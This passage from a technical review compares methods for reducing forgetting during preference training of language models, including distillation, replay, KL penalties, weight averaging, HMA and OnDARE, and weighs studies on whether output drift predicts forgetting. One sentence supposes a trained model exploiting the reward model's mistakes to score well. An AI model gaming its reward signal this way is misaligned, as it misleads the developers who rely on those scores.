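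Li and Hoiem also tried a squared L2 penalty on weight change, at several strengths. Distillation gave a better trade-off, which they suggest is because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. The choice of similarity measure between old and new outputs made little difference.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, changed the inputs on which the student has to match the teacher. Their method, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a small random sample of earlier training examples x, each stored with the logits z that the network gave for it at the time. Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. While the network learns something new, a penalty keeps its current logits h_θ(x) on the stored examples close to the old ones:

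$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

In tests on image classifiers that learned several tasks in sequence, *Learning without Forgetting* did worse on average than two methods that penalise changes to important weights. Dark Experience Replay did far better than all three. It also beat ordinary replay, which stores correct labels instead of logits, in most of the tests. The choice of inputs therefore seems to matter much more for distillation than the choice of loss, though Dark Experience Replay had the advantage of seeing old data.

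Lin and colleagues cite Dark Experience Replay, by Buzzega and colleagues, for their distillation penalty, but they applied the penalty to the new alignment data, as Li and Hoiem did with images from the new task. They tested replay only without a teacher, so they did not test distillation on replayed pretraining text, the closest equivalent of what Buzzega and colleagues found to work best.

### How distillation relates to the KL penalty

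The KL penalty in RLHF also compares the outputs of the trained model with those of the starting model, so it is close to a distillation penalty. The main difference is in how much each token counts. Suppose training changes the logit of token i by a small amount d_i, the starting model gave that token a probability of p_i, and d̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\,(d_i-\bar d)^2, \qquad \lVert\pi_\theta-\pi_0\rVert_2^2 \approx \sum_i p_i^2\,(d_i-\bar d)^2, \qquad \lVert h_\theta-h_0\rVert_2^2 = \sum_i d_i^2$$

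The approximation for KL holds in both directions, because the two directions differ noticeably only once the change is large.

If the logits of a token with probability 0.5 and a token with probability 0.01 change by the same amount relative to the average change, the KL penalty weights the common token 50 times as heavily as the rare one. A squared difference in probabilities weights it 2,500 times as heavily, and a squared difference in logits weights both equally. Matching logits therefore preserves rare alternatives best, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, much of the penalty falls on tokens the model would almost never produce.

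The penalties can also cover different text. PPO computes its KL penalty on answers the current model has just generated, while Lin and colleagues' distillation used the fixed set of chosen answers. Both cover only the prompts used in preference training.

### Replay, PPO's penalty and averaging

For replay, the team added a pretraining term to the objective, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but set its weight λ through the ratio of pretraining text to alignment data in each batch. At λ = 4, a batch contained four times as much pretraining text.

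The PPO experiment compared averaging with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The team couldn't use lower values because, in more than 20 runs, models trained with a coefficient below 0.05 collapsed before reaching their highest possible reward. They suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence. The team ran PPO with three random seeds, kept the best models, and restarted collapsed runs from a checkpoint three rounds earlier.

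Weight averaging takes place after training. It computes a weighted average of each weight before and after preference training:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

An α of 0 gives the starting model, and an α of 1 gives the fully trained one. If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, an α of 0.6 gives 0.26. The team averaged only the weights of the linear layers, which include the attention and feed-forward matrices.

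Averaging also takes very little compute to tune. One training run gives the averaged model for every value of α, whereas trying another strength of L2 penalty requires training another model. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original.

### Which defence had the best curve

Every method without access to pretraining data reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Weight averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others across the settings tried. Lin and colleagues published the curves only as plots, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

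Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. The team suggests that the replay sample was too small to represent every ability. They put the alignment data at 400 million tokens and the pretraining data at 1.2 trillion, so the largest replay sample would be about 0.13% of the pretraining data, though they give 0.03%, which would fit a sample of 400 million tokens. Random web text may contain little French alongside its English translation, so most of the sample probably didn't help with translation.

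OpenAI's results with replay were more favourable, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't test averaging, so the two studies don't really conflict.

With PPO, a larger KL coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but weight averaging preserved more ability at the same reward. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that a stronger penalty is an inefficient way to protect abilities that the training prompts don't use. The averaged model had probably been trained with a KL penalty too, since PPO collapsed at very low coefficients, so the result supports adding averaging to a modest penalty, but not necessarily dropping the penalty.

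### Why averaging might work

Lin and colleagues explain the advantage of averaging by the diversity of features. In their simplified model, a classifier relies on n features of its input, such as an animal's shape or the texture of its coat, and each feature is misleading with probability p. Two classifiers a and b each use n features and have n_o of them in common. If the two tasks have the same set of labels, the accuracy of one classifier is F_p((1−p)√n), where F_p is a function that rises with its argument, and the accuracy of the average is

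$$F_p\!\left((1-p)\,\frac{\sqrt2\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

If each model uses n features and they share n_o of them, the averaged model is then as accurate as a single classifier with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. With 20 features each and none in common, this equals 40. With 10 in common it is about 27, and with all 20 in common it is still 20, so averaging gains nothing. Averaging helps when the models use different features, because those features are unlikely to all fail on the same input. If the two tasks have no labels in common, averaging neither helps nor harms in this theoretical model.

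To apply this to preference training, the team treats the old abilities as task a and alignment as task b. They argue that the two tasks share more in a model's early layers, where both need good representations of words, so averaging those layers should help most.

They tested this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three parts and averaging one part at a time. When they averaged only layers 1 to 8, both the reward and the old abilities improved. The other parts gave different trade-offs. Averaging the early layers had the same effect in models trained with DPO and PPO. Defences against forgetting do not usually raise the reward. The experiment gives some support to the idea that early layers are different.

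However, the theory can't explain the main result. It predicts that averaging never makes performance on either task worse, but averaging the whole model lowered the reward. It also predicts only a small gain when the two models share most of their features, as θ0 and a model fine-tuned from it on about 20,000 answers probably do.

A simpler account is that forgetting and reward both change nonlinearly along the line between the two models. Suppose that the old abilities are best at θ0, that the reward is highest at θ, and that both fall off with the square of the distance from these points. At α = 0.8, the model then has 96% of the full gain in reward and 64% of the forgetting. At α = 0.5, it has 75% of the gain and 25% of the forgetting. Undoing the last stretch of training is therefore worthwhile, because it removes a lot of forgetting and loses very little reward.

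This account doesn't explain why averaging should beat the other defences. If the fall-off were equally steep in every direction, a squared L2 penalty would lead to a model on the same line. Any real advantage must come from differences between directions in weight space, or from how the team tuned the methods.

### A separate ratio for each group of layers

The results for separate layers led Lin and colleagues to give each part of the model its own mixing ratio. They call the method heterogeneous model averaging, or HMA. (The 2023 version calls it adaptive model averaging.) With K parts, HMA looks for the ratios that give the highest reward while keeping their mean at a chosen α:

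$$\max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_{k}\alpha_k = \alpha$$

Solving this directly would take another round of reinforcement learning. Instead, the team had the preference-trained model answer the training prompts and sampled about 2,000 of the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards. They then adjusted the ratios to maximise the probability the averaged model gave these answers. With K = 3, there are only three ratios to adjust, and the method needs no data on the abilities it is meant to preserve.

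HMA had a better trade-off curve than plain averaging, whether the model was trained with rejection sampling, PPO or DPO. Raising the number of parts, K, from 3 to 6 and then 9 at the same mean ratio increased the reward but lowered reading comprehension. This is probably because a search with more freedom finds ways to raise the reward that harm abilities the reward doesn't measure.

An earlier method, AdaMerging, has a similar problem. It chooses a ratio for each layer using data from the tasks a developer wants to protect. When Lin and colleagues gave it labelled data for reading comprehension, the resulting model did poorly on common-sense questions.

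The team also applied HMA to two public 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
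| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores went up, so HMA improved retention without measurably reducing alignment. The increases in win rate are too small to show that it also improved alignment, because with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about 1 point. The table has no scores for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax HMA removed.

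Developers who want to reproduce these results should check which model α applies to. The team recommends α = 0.2, which they found to reduce forgetting without hurting alignment, and they used it for the Zephyr models. By their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the weight change from preference training. It would be surprising if a model kept all its alignment quality after losing four-fifths of that change, so 0.2 may instead be the share given to the starting model.

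### How fair the comparison was

The LoRA runs in the rejection sampling experiments were probably undertrained, because Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines later found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues had used that ratio in their PPO experiments, with 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. They remark that LoRA may reach a higher reward than full fine-tuning under PPO, because fully fine-tuned models tended to collapse before reaching their best.

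A low learning rate would help explain why feed-forward adapters needed rank 512. The adapter's scale may also have contributed. The team kept α, LoRA's scaling factor, at 32 for every rank, so the multiplier α/k was 2 at rank 16 and 1/16 at rank 512. This choice may be reasonable, since Thinking Machines used the same convention, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found more forgetting with a fixed α than with one that grows with the rank. A fairer test would tune the learning rate and the scale at each rank.

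Distillation was tuned even less, with only three penalty weights tried (0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1). If the penalty compares probabilities, as the formula indicates, the two smaller weights were far too weak to matter. The squared distance between two probability distributions can't exceed 2, so those weights add at most 0.00002 and 0.002 to the loss for each token. Even the largest adds at most 0.2.

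The range of weights makes more sense if the team compared logits, as Buzzega and colleagues did. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a change of 1 in every logit gives a squared distance of 32,000, and the three weights give penalties of 0.32, 32 and 3,200. The best weight could then easily lie between two of the values tried. In either case, the experiment is weak evidence of how well distillation could work with careful tuning.

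Averaging, by contrast, had the advantage that trying a new value of α takes almost no compute, so the team could test many closely spaced values. Early stopping had only four checkpoints from a single run, and each new setting of the remaining methods required another training run. A method with more points is more likely to produce a good one, especially when the scores are noisy.

Early stopping and averaging also seem to have used models from the original ten rounds, in which the model learned on-policy, from its own fresh answers. The penalties, LoRA and distillation used models retrained on the stored answers. If on-policy training causes less forgetting, that may explain part of averaging's advantage over the retrained models. This difference wouldn't explain why averaging beat early stopping or, in the PPO experiment, a stronger KL penalty.

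The measure of alignment has a weakness too, because the same reward model appears to have chosen the training answers and scored the results. A model that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would lose reward when averaged back towards θ0, even if people liked its answers just as much. The results would then overstate how much all the defences reduce alignment. The GPT-4 judgements of the Zephyr models avoid this problem but cover only HMA and the original models.

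OpenLLaMA-3B is also small and old, and its instruction tuning was light. Modern models train for much longer on mathematics, code and instructions before preference training, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

### A partial retest with DPO

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared several of the same defences, though not distillation, on newer models. They used DPO instead of rejection sampling and trained two Qwen1.5 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 answer pairs ranked by GPT-4.

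Each table cell gives the average score over seven categories of general ability, then the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate adjusted for answer length. OnDARE is the team's own method.

| Training | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 / 3.99% | 57.3 / 10.71% | 57.7 / 22.92% |
| Plain DPO | 41.8 / 4.79% | 58.4 / 11.66% | 58.0 / 24.10% |
| DPO with adjusted KL penalty | 42.2 / 4.81% | 58.5 / 11.74% | 59.0 / 23.08% |
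| DPO with LoRA | 41.7 / 4.56% | 58.6 / 11.33% | 58.6 / 23.94% |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 42.0 / 3.83% | 58.2 / 10.01% | 56.8 / 24.12% |
| DPO with OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.84% | 59.5 / 11.94% | 59.3 / 25.67% |

Weight averaging had no clear advantage in this comparison, and LoRA and the KL penalty did at least as well overall. On both Qwen models, averaging gave a lower win rate than before DPO, so by that measure it removed all the benefit of preference training. On Llama, it kept the win rate but had the lowest general score in the table.

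These results don't overturn Lin and colleagues' ranking, because plain DPO caused no alignment tax on average. The general score stayed level on the smallest model and rose on the other two, so the defences had little forgetting to prevent. Some individual abilities did get worse: the smallest model lost 3.3 points on agent tasks, and Qwen1.5-7B lost 3.3 points on a test of whether the model avoids switching languages mid-answer. The table gives only one result per method, not a curve, and most of the differences are small.

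OnDARE builds averaging into training. The team calls this an online merging optimiser, because it merges models at every step instead of once at the end. Let τ be the weight change that instruction tuning made to the pretrained model, and Δθ the update that the ordinary optimiser proposes. OnDARE randomly sets most entries of both to zero, which the formula writes as 𝓕, and then applies a weighted sum:

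$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{F}(\tau)$$

Training remained stable even when OnDARE discarded 99.95% of each update. OnDARE had the highest general score and raised the win rate on all three models. On Llama, about 70% of its gain in general ability over plain DPO came from the language-switching test.

Although the idea grew out of averaging, OnDARE doesn't pull the model back to its starting point. Preference training begins at the end of τ, so adding more of τ pushes the model further in the direction that instruction tuning had already taken it. The push is also extremely small. The best general scores came at α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, and over 1,000 steps that adds up to at most 0.05% of τ. It is hard to see how so small a change could protect much, but switching it off leaves something close to ChildTuning, a method that only drops parts of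 the updates, and ChildTuning had lower general scores than OnDARE on Llama and the smaller Qwen model. (The published figures for ChildTuning on Qwen1.5-7B are inconsistent.)

The approach was most useful when the KL penalty was very weak. With β = 0.001 on Qwen1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, from 6.97 to 6.25. A variant called OnTIES, which keeps the largest changes instead of random ones, stayed above 6.9. At the usual β of 0.1, the two were about equal. The method has to store τ in memory during training, and it works with LoRA only if the instruction tuning also used LoRA.

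## Whether drift in outputs predicts forgetting

Lin and colleagues' comparison ranks the defences but doesn't explain why one training run forgets more than another. If one measurable quantity determined forgetting, developers could track it during training and judge every defence by how well it limits that quantity. In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal of MIT propose that the quantity is drift in the model's outputs on the new task:

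$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Two runs with the same divergence should then forget roughly the same amount, whatever algorithm produced them. Developers could measure the divergence on prompts from the new task, without any data on the old abilities. The claim is surprising because those prompts may not use the old abilities at all. The divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF penalty, so it rises steeply when the model stops giving answers it used to give.

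### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The MIT team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, in which the model writes calls to other software. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each prompt (here 64) and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

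They measured retention on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, HumanEval, IFEval (instruction following) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They trained dozens of models at different settings and compared trade-off curves. With reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop.

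The team then plotted forgetting against KL divergence for all the language models. A quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

### A toy task with many right answers

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the team built a small test called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and answers with a digit label, and any even label is correct for an even digit. The team first trained the network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then only on digits, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

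Many different models can score perfectly on this task. Suppose that when the starting network is shown an even digit, it gives each of the five even labels 18% of the time and an odd label the other 10%. Training could teach it to give each even label 20% of the time, or to answer 0 every time. Both trained models are always right, but the KL divergence from the trained to the starting model is 0.11 nats in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

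The team ran GRPO and supervised training on two arbitrary sets of labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Each method had about 500 runs, counting intermediate checkpoints. The two sets of labels gave different trade-off curves, but forgetting followed the same function of KL divergence under every method, with an R² of 0.96.

This correlation could arise because harder training increases both drift and forgetting. The team therefore computed the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the starting model's answers, by removing wrong labels and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest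 that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

However, the oracle experiment may make KL look more important than it is. In the original training, each digit's label was a random digit of the right parity, so the oracle labels were probably close to the ones the network first learned from. Training on such familiar labels would probably do little damage, whatever the role of KL.

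### Why weight change and rank predict less

The team fitted the same kind of curve to other candidate quantities in the toy task:

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained to starting model | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
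| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 / L2 | 0.52 / 0.55 |

The KL direction used in the RLHF penalty predicted forgetting nearly as well as the proposed one. Weight change was a much worse predictor, even when the team used old-task data to estimate which weights mattered. This is a reason to expect less from penalties on weight change, such as Lin and colleagues' L1 and L2 penalties, than from penalties on output drift.

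Other researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. The MIT team traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models' performance did not change.

Rank couldn't explain the difference either, because every algorithm produced full-rank weight changes. The team never varied rank, so restricting it could still help. But if output drift determines forgetting, LoRA should help only as far as it reduces that drift, which may not be much. In Sun and colleagues' PPO runs, LoRA didn't keep drift low without a KL penalty. Weights can still matter within one method, since Shuttleworth and colleagues linked intruder dimensions to forgetting under LoRA.

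### On-policy data or negative examples

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. The team separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Off-policy** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

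1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The team used this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-1\big)\big]$$

SimPO's chosen answers y_w came from the supervised data, and its rejected answers y_l were wrong answers from another model. SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, while 1–0 Reinforce gave a trade-off similar to GRPO's. At the same accuracy, the on-policy methods had drifted much less. So contrasting good answers with bad ones does not seem to protect old abilities if the answers come from other models.

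This is the MIT experiment most relevant to DPO, which also usually trains on fixed pairs. But DPO at β = 0.1 mostly stops learning from a pair after shifting the log-probability gap between its two answers by 30 nats, wherever the gap started, while SimPO mostly stops once the correct answer leads by about 4. SimPO therefore moves a pair further than DPO does if the starting model ranks it badly wrong, but less far if the model ranks the two answers about level. DPO could drift more or less than SimPO, depending on the pairs.

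The learning rates also make the comparison uncertain. The team tried SimPO at the same rates as supervised fine-tuning, from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, while Lin and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning with PPO. SimPO might have caused less forgetting at a lower learning rate.

### Why policy gradients stay close to the starting model

Suppose a model with distribution p samples answers and keeps only those that pass a test. The kept answers follow p with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If S is the set of passing answers, and q is any distribution that always passes, then

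$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered distribution p(·|S). Filtering a model's own answers therefore gives the closest distribution to p that never fails.

A policy gradient step, the basic update in reinforcement learning, moves the model towards the filtered version of its current distribution. The MIT team proves that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, of all the models that always pass. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers pulls the model towards whichever correct answers the data contains, regardless of how far they are from the starting model.

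The team acknowledges that the proof requires a family of distributions with a geometry that neural networks generally lack. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that without this geometry, the model may instead collapse onto one passing answer. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of a tendency than as a guarantee.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the drift a model needs for its improvement from the drift it could have avoided. Let z be the starting model's success rate and α the trained model's. For each prompt,

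$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)= z\log\frac{z}{\alpha}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha} + z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^+\|\pi_\theta^+)+(1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^-\|\pi_\theta^-)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the distributions within correct and incorrect answers. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats. Any divergence above that comes from changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers or of the incorrect ones. The paper concludes that this extra drift causes extra forgetting, but this conclusion assumes the relation between KL and forgetting, so it doesn't add evidence for that relation.

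### A weaker correlation in *Retaining by Doing*

Howard Chen and colleagues at Princeton released *Retaining by Doing* in October 2025. They trained Llama 3 models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion) on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests.

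The supervised runs used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team also ran GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the other tasks, both in points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
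| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO often learned more and forgot almost nothing, so its advantage can't come from learning less. Removing its KL penalty made little difference except for Llama on IFEval. The Princeton and MIT teams agree that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less.

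They disagree about whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across all the Princeton team's models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 (a linear R² of 0.27). The following table covers the two smaller models. Self-SFT is supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote before training began. Each cell gives the KL divergence, then the average loss on the other tasks.

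| Model and new task | Self-SFT | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

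GRPO had the lowest drift and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method that drifted less forgot more. KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning here, but it doesn't reliably rank the supervised runs by how much they forget.

The correlation of 0.52 understates the relationship between drift and forgetting, because it pools tasks on which the divergence has very different scales. Qwen lost 14 points after drifting by 3.0 on MMLU, while Llama lost nothing after drifting by 70.6 on Countdown. The team also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. But pooling can't explain the reversals within a row. At the least, a developer can't pick a safe level of KL on one task and apply it to another.

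### Two modes, and fresh data

The Princeton team's own explanation uses a simulation in which bell curves represent old and new behaviour, reverse KL represents reinforcement learning, and forward KL represents supervised fine-tuning. When the model was a single curve, it forgot slightly more under reverse KL, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour, compared with 0.64 under forward KL. When the model had two curves, reverse KL moved the spare one onto the new behaviour and left the old one largely unchanged, while forward KL took probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The model also began to forget under reverse KL when the team placed the new behaviour further away.

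*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives similar results for a mixture of two modes. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes all probability from the old mode, while replay preserves that probability in proportion to the share of old data. Reinforcement learning keeps the old mode because the KL penalty builds the starting model's behaviour into the target. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO retained old abilities without one in both teams' experiments.

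The Princeton team also tested how fresh the data needs to be. Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting, even though the starting model had written every answer. When the current model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting and still reached the accuracy of ordinary supervised training. Developers might get a similar benefit in DPO by generating new pairs between rounds, but the team didn't test preference pairs.

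### Learning rate as a rival explanation

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) casts doubt on how much on-policy data matters. It revisits the Princeton team's worst case, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost 38.5 points after supervised training on MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no forgetting. The Princeton team had tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, but the model learned less, even with more passes over the data.

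The MIT team had reported that Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all reached high accuracy on its chemistry questions only with substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also used these questions, to train Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered its general ability by 1.4 points. When they chose the settings by chemistry score alone, the gain was 2.2 points larger and the loss was 7.1 points larger.

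This result is consistent with the KL relation, because a lower learning rate probably reduces output drift too. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight change nor the training loss distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically, much as the MIT team had found for weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that low learning rates in supervised fine-tuning implicitly preserve the starting model's features and abilities.

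Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of on-policy data more cleanly. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the new task, into a 1-billion-parameter one. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the answers. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both rates, so the higher rate caused more forgetting with little or no gain in accuracy.

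The experiment leaves out a possible advantage of reinforcement learning, which is that a reward for correctness lets the model settle on any correct answer, including one it already favours. A fixed teacher pulls the student towards the same distribution regardless of which model writes the training text. On-policy data may therefore help mainly when the objective can be met in more than one way, which would fit the MIT team's oracle experiment.

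### Measuring drift on the old tasks

The proposed relation measures drift on new prompts, not on the old ones where forgetting happens. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of earlier tasks. A KL penalty on the current task reduced learning and did not prevent the forgetting.

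They prove a bound on the fall in expected reward on an old task:

$$|\text{change in reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D̄_old is the average KL divergence per token from the old model to the new one, measured on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token limits the loss of reward to 0.1. At 0.02 nats the limit is 1, which is the largest loss possible. The bound is too loose to predict forgetting in practice, but it does show that a developer would need to control drift on the old task. Luo and colleagues argue that drift on new prompts can substitute for this measure only when the old and new tasks are similar.

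Even on the old tasks, more drift doesn't always mean more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured KL divergence on the retention benchmarks. The reinforcement learning model retained more than the supervised one despite a larger divergence. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model had relied on, compared with 52% for the supervised model. But the team began reinforcement learning from the supervised model and measured drift on different prompts from the MIT team's, so this isn't a direct replication of the MIT work.

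*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study, found a similar mismatch when measuring drift with maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL. A heavily trained supervised model and a model distilled from it on-policy had drifted by almost the same amount (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first retained 83% of its old performance and the second 95%.

### From correct answers to human preferences

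The MIT and Princeton experiments rewarded answers for being correct, which a program can check. The argument for minimal drift depends on this more than it might seem. In the MIT team's derivation, a policy gradient step moves the model towards its current distribution multiplied by the reward. If the model could complete each step exactly, its distribution after t steps would be

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)^t$$

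When r is 0 or 1, raising it to a power changes nothing, so the model stops at the filtered distribution. A reward model gives graded scores. If two equally common answers score 1 and 0.8, the first is 1.25 times as likely as the second after one step and about 87 times as likely after 20. Training keeps moving the model towards the highest-scoring answer, and only a penalty or an early stop prevents it from getting there.

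Preference training also leaves a model less room to keep its usual style. A chemistry answer can be correct in that style, but judges often reward style itself, and when they do, the model must change its outputs to improve.

Older results from preference training suggest that on-policy data isn't enough by itself to prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's PPO stage was on-policy and had a KL penalty, yet reading comprehension and translation still got worse. Lin and colleagues' model also forgot while training on its own best answers. The Princeton team tested conversation only as an ability the model might forget. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval stayed near 42% after reinforcement learning on Countdown but fell to zero after supervised training.

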